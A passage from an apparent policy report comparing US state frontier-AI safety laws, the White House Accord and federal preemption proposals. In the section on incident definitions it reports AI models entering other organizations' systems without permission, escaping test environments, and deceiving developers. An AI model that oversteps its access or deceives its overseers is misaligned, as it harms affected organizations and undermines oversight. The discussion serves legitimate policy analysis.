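Hochul's stated reason was that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The objection has some merit, because a developer could not know in advance which risks a court would consider unreasonable. But California's text is no more specific about what a framework must achieve.

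New York kept or added several provisions that California lacks. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's insurance regulator, to administer the law. Developers pay for the office, and the department may write regulations.

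A large developer must also file a statement of its ownership and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. This requirement is much weaker than an insurance licence, because the office does not have to judge whether the company is fit to operate. But the state does learn whom it is regulating, while insurance regulators are still trying to find out who the data vendors are.

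### Illinois adds an auditor

Bores's original bill required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. It reappeared in Illinois's SB 315. According to Digital Policy Alert, the state's Senate passed SB 315 on May 21, 2026, after four floor amendments, the legislature gave it final approval on May 29, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law to use "the same core regulatory template".

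The Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, assesses the developer's internal controls, and must report any material departures from the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

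The audit gives Illinois a better way to check compliance than California has, but it covers only whether the company has followed the law and its own framework. An auditor could therefore approve a company that had faithfully carried out a weak plan. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and it can redact parts of the report that the state sees.

The Illinois bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but few exist for frontier AI. If the state does not specify what an audit must include, developers could choose the least demanding audit.

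### One incident, three clocks

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words, but they changed the deadline, much as states did with the NAIC's data security law.

| State | Time to report | The clock starts when | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
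| Illinois | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe so | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

If a developer learned the key facts on a Monday but did not reach a formal conclusion until Friday, the reporting period in Illinois would start on Monday. In New York, the developer might argue that the word "or" lets the period start on Friday, although that reading would make the second half of the clause pointless. All three states require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

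A developer can meet every deadline by reporting within 72 hours of first having good reason to suspect an incident, so the differences are easier to handle than the 28 versions of #668 an insurer faces. It would still have to send separate reports during an emergency. Agreeing on a common form should be fairly easy with only three states involved, but it will become harder with each state that writes its own.

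The shared definition of a reportable incident is a larger problem than the deadlines. It covers theft of a model or loss of control over it only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that during 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A break-in that injured nobody and involved no such deception would probably not be reportable in any of the three states.

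The three statutes also leave out the strongest part of the Seoul promise, a requirement that developers hold back any model that exceeds their own risk limits. A developer that includes this commitment in its framework commits a violation by breaking it, but the developer can remove the commitment. Commissioners similarly dropped "proxy discrimination", the most demanding phrase in the NAIC's AI principles, when they turned the principles into a bulletin. The EU's code kept a stopping rule, which bars signatories from proceeding with a model whose risks they have judged unacceptable.

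### Colorado's general AI act

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing, education, health care and similar matters. Companies that built or used such a system had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that managed its risks and documented its system as the act described could claim a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The attorney general could penalize violations under the state's consumer protection law.

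Colorado's law had all three parts of a binding rule, but the state replaced it before it took effect. Legislators first moved its start date from February to June 30, 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026). The AI company xAI challenged the law in federal court, and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce it that summer while the new legislation was pending. On April 27 the court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state House passed a replacement by 57 votes to 6 on May 9 (PPC Land, 2026), and Governor Polis signed it five days later.

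The new act, SB 26-189, regulates "automated decision-making technology". The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines this as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output such as predictions, rankings or scores. When this technology materially influences an important decision about someone, the companies involved must disclose and document its use, and the person gains rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

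Colorado's law no longer includes a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The remaining duties, such as sending a notice, are easier to enforce. A new provision voids contract clauses that would make another party cover the cost of a company's own discriminatory acts involving AI systems the law covers (Holland & Knight, 2026). For example, a software vendor could not use its contract to make an employer pay for the vendor's own discrimination.

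Both acts treat insurers separately. Under the 2024 act, an insurer counted as fully compliant if it was subject to Colorado's 2021 statute on insurers' use of external data and the commissioner's rules under it. Holland & Knight considers the 2026 act's accommodations for insurers and other regulated sectors more developed than those in the 2024 act.

Insurers were exempt from the general AI act, but they are still bound by the 2021 statute's ban on unfair discrimination, which an existing department enforces. Other companies were released from the general act's duty before it took effect, though they must still obey older civil rights laws on jobs, housing and credit.

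### Virginia, Connecticut and Texas

No other state enacted Colorado's 2024 approach in full. Virginia's legislature passed a somewhat narrower bill on high-risk AI in early 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March, arguing that it would burden businesses and lead to job losses. Connecticut's Senate passed a broad AI bill from Senator James Maroney in 2024 and a reduced version in 2025. Governor Ned Lamont opposed Maroney's approach, and the House did not vote on either bill.

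Texas began with the bill most similar to Colorado's text, but the law it enacted differs from that text more than any other state's. Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed a bill in December 2024 that would have required reasonable care and impact assessments for high-risk systems. A much shorter replacement followed in March 2025 and became law that June. For private companies, it mainly prohibits a few intentional misuses of AI, such as developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A worse outcome for one group does not by itself prove that intent.

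An example shows how much changed between the versions. An employer buys software to screen job applications, and it rejects women more often than equally qualified men, though nobody intended this.

| Law | What the attorney general would have to ask |
|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Did the vendor and the employer take reasonable care to prevent this? |
| Colorado, 2026 | Did they meet their duties on notice, records and applicants' rights? |
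| Texas, 2025 | Did anyone intend to discriminate? |

The first question is the hardest to answer, and it is the only one about whether the companies tried to prevent the harm. Texas's question is simple, but the state would seldom win such a case because internal evidence of intent is rare. The rejected applicants could still sue under federal employment law, which can cover unintentional discrimination.

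Texas also exempts insurers from its ban on intentional discrimination if they are already subject to insurance statutes on unfair discrimination or unfair practices. This weakens Michael Conway's case for an AI model law as a way to keep other authorities out of insurance, because Texas insurers got their exemption with only a bulletin and the ordinary insurance code in place. However, the Texas law is much lighter than Colorado's, so legislators had less reason to refuse the exemption.

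### Who wrote the bills, and who paid to influence them

The Colorado, Connecticut, Virginia and Texas bills were similar because Maroney and the sponsors of the other three had compared ideas in a working group he led, which included legislators from more than 40 states. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank with many corporate supporters, convened the meetings. The group helped members use similar definitions, but it had no official model act, no vote on a text and no staff to defend one in each capital, so sponsors had to negotiate alone when a governor objected.

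Companies also supplied ideas and wording. Workday, which sells hiring software, promoted language on impact assessments to legislators in several states, according to news reports in 2024. A vendor like Workday has an interest in rules it can meet, and its customers may trust its product more if the law requires testing. To find out whether Workday's language weakened any particular bill, someone would have to compare the texts line by line, as researchers have done for other interest groups.

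Advocacy groups are the better-documented drafters of the frontier laws. An analysis for the California Legislature lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the sources of SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Other states then took wording directly from California's law. New York's amended act repeats the finding about industry best practice almost word for word, and all three states list the same ten subjects for a framework.

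In August 2025, OpenAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly offered developers the same two ways to comply. The match shows that the idea had reached Illinois legislators or their advisers, but not who wrote the clause. SB 315, the separate bill that Illinois passed, recognizes only federal standards, and only if they are roughly as strict as its own.

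Leading the Future, a political group opposed to strict state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It soon named Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes how an organization financed by the same two backers ran a related campaign for a federal law to override state ones. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

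The spending may have made governors more cautious, but nothing published connects it to a particular change in a bill. The New York bill was awaiting Hochul's decision when the campaign against Bores began, but she also had a simpler reason to prefer California's text, since companies would have to follow it anyway. Unlike the NAIC's drafting groups, New York's governor and legislators negotiated the RAISE Act in private, so the public can compare the texts from before and after the negotiations but can't see what changes were requested.

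### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the federal government returned to voluntary promises. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to Mascellino, developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

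1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The Accord creates no new legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text says that laws or regulations might eventually follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start".

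On December 3 the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the Accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By December 31 each company must have an internal safety team and an outside auditor. Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company can miss a deadline without penalty.

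Meta promised to hire an auditor by January 1, so it should be clear on that date whether it has. It is less clear what the auditor must examine, because the deadline for hiring one comes before the deadline for the control standards. The companies would do better to leave the scope of the first audits open until the standards exist.

Companies might face some consequences under existing law. Days after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission raised the possibility of legal action over unsafe AI products (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). A company that publicly and falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might also violate consumer protection law by deceiving its customers. In October the task force warned developers to report security incidents or face unspecified consequences, but in November it urged agencies to limit companies'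 liability for at least 12 months to encourage more reporting.

Limited protection for companies that come forward can be sensible. Colorado's insurance statute offers some, but insurers there are also legally required to report. The Accord's signatories would receive such protection without having to report.

State law could make federal standards binding. California and New York allow their agencies to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own rules. A developer may then choose to follow the federal document instead, but it violates state law if it makes that choice and doesn't comply. Illinois has a similar clause but also requires the federal document to provide for independent audits. The Accord seems too general to qualify. But if the task force's standards become official guidance with firm rules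 on reporting and audits, a state could add the penalties that the federal government left out.

### How well the insurance findings fit

In insurance, states more readily adopted simple model laws, and the two families of AI law seem to fit that pattern. The Colorado act of 2024 applied to employers, banks, landlords, hospitals and the companies that sold them software, while the frontier laws apply to a handful of developers. Texas and Colorado both managed to pass a law by shortening the list of duties.

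The number of opponents explains why some AI laws spread and others stalled at least as well as the length of the text does. SB 53 is long and technical, and Illinois made its version longer by adding audits. SB 53 was easy to pass mainly because it required little change from the leading companies, most of which had already published frameworks. NCOIL's act on credit scoring spread under similar conditions.

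States also tend to adopt a model law when they have no similar law. No state had a law on catastrophic AI risk before 2025. Every state already had some law against discrimination, so opponents of Colorado's approach could argue that it duplicated existing rules, just as insurers' associations did at NCOIL.

The finding on neighbours only partly fits these laws. California, New York and Illinois share no borders, but Democrats control all three governments. Shared politics did not guarantee a governor's support in Connecticut or Colorado, where Democratic governors had doubts about their own party's bills. In this small group of states, governors had more influence than neighbours. Governors forced New York's rewrite, ended Virginia's bill and helped to stop Connecticut's.

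Of the explanations drawn from the insurance cases, outside pressure fits these laws least well. Federal officials threatened to take over insurance regulation unless states passed a law, but they have mostly opposed state AI laws outside insurance. The two families of laws fared differently under that opposition. Colorado retreated during a lawsuit, while Illinois passed its act anyway. Pritzker presented the Illinois act as a substitute for the federal law that Congress had failed to pass, according to Capitol News Illinois. Colorado's sponsors faced opposition from businesses in their own state as well as from Washington, so federal opposition may have hastened a retreat that was already likely.

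California has also filled much of the role that the NAIC fills for insurance, by giving other states a text to work from. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois have used it. But nobody maintains the shared text. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the thresholds each year from 2027, New York's regulators can write their own rules, and Illinois has created an AI Cabinet to propose further policies (Szalinski, 2026, *Illinois Governor Creates Cabinet to Explore AI Regulation*). The resulting changes could improve each state's law but make the three laws less alike.

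Three states in ten months is slow by the NAIC's standard, which is adoption by a majority of states within three years. But a low count matters less here than in insurance, because a framework published in California describes an AI model that people use in every state. A fourth state that copied SB 53 would therefore gain little beyond the power to impose its own penalties, unless it added a duty that the earlier laws lacked, as Illinois did.

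## Deciding whether a federal law should replace state AI laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. Congress has considered several proposals to override them since 2025, and President Trump has tried to restrain the states without such a statute. Congress has five main options.

| Option | What states could do | Best argument for it | Main drawback |
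|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | Anything the Constitution allows | States can act quickly and learn from one another | Companies may face fifty sets of rules, and some residents get no protection |
| Federal minimum (a "floor") | Add stricter rules | Everyone gets basic protection | State rules still differ |
| Federal maximum (a "ceiling") | Add nothing to the federal rule | One rule covers the whole market | Only Congress can repair a weak or outdated rule |
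| Temporary freeze | Nothing on the subject until the freeze ends | Congress gets time to write a standard | If Congress does nothing, nobody regulates the subject in the meantime |
| Conditional threat | Avoid a federal rule by agreeing on their own | States keep control but have a deadline | States may do only the minimum needed to avoid the federal rule |

### From the moratorium to the executive order

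The first and broadest attempt to block state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the bill covered laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It set no federal rules to replace them.

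Route Fifty's *Stopping federal moratorium empowers states to continue robust, tailored AI oversight* (2025) recounts that senators first tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. They then considered a five-year version, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates senators' support for state regulation, because a compromise had just collapsed. Even Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the moratorium, voted to drop it.

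That November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report from a think tank that opposed preemption. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had called for national standards. Attorneys general of both parties, from 35 states and the District of Columbia, warned of "disastrous consequences" if Congress blocked state laws (*Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*, Insurance Journal, 2025). Congress passed the defence bill without the provision.

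On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety and on states' own purchase and use of AI, among other subjects, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Issues Statement Regarding AI Executive Order*.

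An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal one. The funding condition can work without a judge, but only on states that would rather have the money than keep the law.

### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would impose federal duties. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, much as they do under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and report critical incidents within 15 days.

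The draft is stricter than the state laws in some ways. Its auditors would need a federal licence and would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate, whereas Illinois's auditors check only whether the developer followed it. Developers would have to report incidents even if no one was injured, so the draft could cover a break-in that the three state laws would probably miss. But unlike the state laws, it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer.

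In exchange, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would not override general laws or laws on how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed the laws it expected the draft to displace: the three frontier laws, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content.

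Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, thinks the list would be much longer. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he predicts that courts would consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a chatbot law that companies can obey only by retraining their models might count as a rule on development. Bullock also expects the draft to displace Texas's 2025 AI law and Colorado's 2026 replacement act.

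That is a prediction, since no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". But American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also questions where development ends and deployment begins. The sponsors could settle much of the dispute by naming the affected state laws in the bill. Bullock would accept replacing state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting with federal rules on the same three subjects.

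The sponsors moved towards that position in July by introducing a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those three areas. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the bill as drawn from the June draft. On November 19 Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force.

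Cruz, Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill in the Senate. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on their talks. The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

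This duty would be much stronger than the ones the state frontier laws impose, because those laws let each company decide how demanding its framework is. But the negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws the bill would displace.

### Where things stood in December 2026

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), and any bill that Congress has not passed by then must start again. In June, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued that preemption would need support from both parties. That need is even more likely with a Democratic Congress and a Republican president who can veto its bills.

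The administration's legal campaign has also produced few results in court. The Justice Department and the AI company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act, but the state replaced the act before any court decided whether it was valid. In Minnesota, xAI is challenging a ban on "nudification" tools, which create fake nude images of people. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI in August, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

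In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed its law by then. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the commission that it has no authority to preempt state law.

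### Why insurance is different

A valid federal law normally prevails over a conflicting state law. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a state law regulating insurance prevails instead, unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. Lawyers call this "reverse preemption".

Two Supreme Court cases show the limits of state authority over insurance. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), a federal law allowed national banks in small towns to sell insurance, but Florida prohibited many banks from doing so. The Court held that the federal law prevailed because it specifically related to insurance. In *Humana v. Forsyth* (1999), customers sued a health insurer under a federal racketeering law. The Court let the case continue because the federal law added a remedy without conflicting with Nevada's insurance code. Congress can therefore override state insurance law if it does so clearly,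 and it can add duties for insurers that do not interfere with state rules.

A general AI moratorium would not meet the Barnett Bank standard. In a December 4, 2025 letter to congressional leaders, NAIC officers argued that state rules on insurers' AI would remain in force under such a moratorium (NAIC, 2025). This argument is strong for Colorado's 2021 statute, which legislators wrote for insurers, and it also applies to the rating and claims statutes behind the AI model bulletin. It is weaker for a general AI law that happens to cover insurers, because the state did not enact that law to regulate insurance.

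The 2026 House bills would affect insurers less than the moratorium would, because the bills leave states free to regulate how companies use AI. But an insurer that trains its own pricing model is also developing AI. If a court treated Colorado's documentation rules for such a model as rules on development, the 1945 Act would probably still protect those rules.

Vendors are a harder case. The NAIC's planned framework would cover companies that build models for insurers but hold no insurance licence. A vendor could argue that a state regulating its models is regulating software, not the business of insurance. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that an insurer's contracts with pharmacies were not part of that business. But the case concerned antitrust law, and the Court later read the protection for state laws more broadly. Regulators would have a stronger legal position if they placed the duty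 on the insurer that uses the model.

The 1945 Act helps states contest the Federal Trade Commission's theory, because the commission's main statute applies to insurance only where states do not regulate it. The Act gives them no defence against the executive order's funding condition, because that condition does not override any state law.

### The NAIC's position

The NAIC opposes any broad moratorium and asks Congress, at minimum, to explicitly exempt state regulation of insurers' AI. It expects states to win in court under the 1945 Act but worries about the uncertainty before courts rule. It also objects to definitions of AI broad enough to cover calculations in "millions if not hundreds of millions of Excel spreadsheets". A moratorium with such a definition could stop a regulator from reviewing an ordinary pricing formula.

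The NAIC asked the administration for a similar assurance in its *Statement from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (2025), issued five days after the executive order. State legislators objected too. Officers of NCOIL (2025) said they were "greatly disturbed" by the order and expected the courts to have a say.

The NAIC's legal argument is better than its account of what states have done. It told Congress that its bulletin requires insurers to have AI governance programmes, but the bulletin says only that they are expected to. It also said that over half the states had adopted the bulletin or similar guidance and that "more are following suit". The claim about over half the states is correct if the four states with their own instruments are included, but adoption of the bulletin had almost stopped by then. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation*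 (March 2026) called state supervision "highly coordinated and consistent", although 22 states had neither the bulletin nor a listed alternative. An exemption would preserve those states' authority whether or not they used it.

### Estimates of what differing laws cost

The sponsors of the June draft justified preemption partly by the need for uniformity, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Some of the best-known estimates of what differing state laws cost come from privacy and insurance.

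In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that if all fifty states passed privacy laws, those laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. The estimate includes both compliance costs and wider economic losses, such as less effective advertising. Many of those losses would also occur under a single strict federal law.

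Consultants for California's justice department estimated in 2019 that businesses would spend up to $55 billion preparing for the state's first privacy act. They multiplied the number of affected businesses by an assumed cost for each, from $50,000 for the smallest to $2 million for the largest. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. It also covers only one state's law, so it doesn't measure the cost of differences between state laws.

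A 2013 report from the Treasury's insurance office cited a McKinsey estimate that state-based regulation cost life insurers an extra $5.7 billion a year and property and casualty insurers an extra $7.2 billion. It also cited a finding that regulation cost insurers 6.8 times as much per dollar of premium in the United States as in Britain. But some of that gap could reflect closer supervision, which customers might want to pay for.

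Supporters of preemption also point to the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted only about 100 adopted measures that year. Companies may pay lawyers to track the other bills, but they do not have to comply with them.

Opponents argue that cost estimates leave out the harms that state laws prevent. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" while Congress stalled. The opponents' argument is a fair objection to using a cost figure alone, but it does not show that the benefits of state laws exceed their costs.

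A useful estimate would compare what a company pays to follow every state's law with what it would pay to follow one equally strict federal law.

### A worked example

Suppose that in 2028 a developer with $2 billion in revenue must follow the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Suppose also that it spends 1,000 hours writing a safety framework and 40 hours checking it against each additional state's law. It also has to report two incidents, each of which takes 30 hours to write up and 10 hours to adapt for each additional state.

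| Duty | Required by | Hours if it starts afresh in each state | Hours if it reuses its work | Hours under one equally strict federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All three | 3,000 | 1,080 | 1,000 |
| Outside audit | Illinois | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Two incident reports | All three | 180 | 100 | 60 |
| Ownership filing | New York and Illinois | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | | 3,800 | 1,800 | 1,670 |

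One framework can satisfy all three states if it is as detailed as New York requires. The reporting deadlines differ but don't conflict, because a report that meets the shortest deadline meets them all.

The differences between the states therefore add 130 hours to this developer's work. An analyst who assumed that the developer started over in every state would get 2,130 hours, about 16 times as many. If Congress instead passed a weaker law with no audit or ownership filing, the developer would save 740 hours, but 610 of them would come from dropping those two requirements.

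Each additional state that copied these laws without requiring a second audit would add 70 hours of work for the developer. If all fifty states had such laws, the developer would spend 5,090 hours, about three times the total under one federal law. A company of this size could afford the roughly two and a half full-time employees needed, but a small employer facing fifty different laws on hiring software might struggle with far fewer hours. States could themselves remove up to 30 of each additional 70 hours by agreeing on a common incident report and a joint registry.

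None of the duties in the table conflict. They would if, for example, one state required developers to keep all training data for three years for auditors to inspect, while another required them to delete a resident's data within 30 days of a request. A developer could not obey both. Federal preemption would be much easier to justify for such a conflict than for a difference in deadlines.

### Choosing what to replace

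Congress can choose different options for different duties. A federal maximum suits incident forms and deadlines, where states gain little by differing. A federal minimum is better for safety requirements, because a state can then respond to a new risk before Congress does.

If federal law only sets a minimum, somebody has to decide whether a state law is more protective. The privacy provisions of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act give that decision to a federal agency. An agency under an administration hostile to state AI laws might rule against most of them, so states would need a right to appeal to a court. Comparing whole laws could also be difficult. Virginia's data security law, for example, is stricter than the NAIC's model on some points and looser on others. Judging each duty separately would avoid that problem.

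The best argument for a temporary freeze is that it expires if the federal rules disappoint. But a freeze blocks future state laws, and Bullock expects states to pass stronger ones in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the June draft's preemption would end three years after enactment. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that developers would have up to a year to hire their first auditor, so a third of the freeze could pass before anyone outside a company had checked its framework. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty replacing it takes effect.

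The federal government could let the states draft a common incident report but threaten consequences if they miss a deadline. As with the earlier insurance deadlines, the threat would work best if the consequences were automatic.
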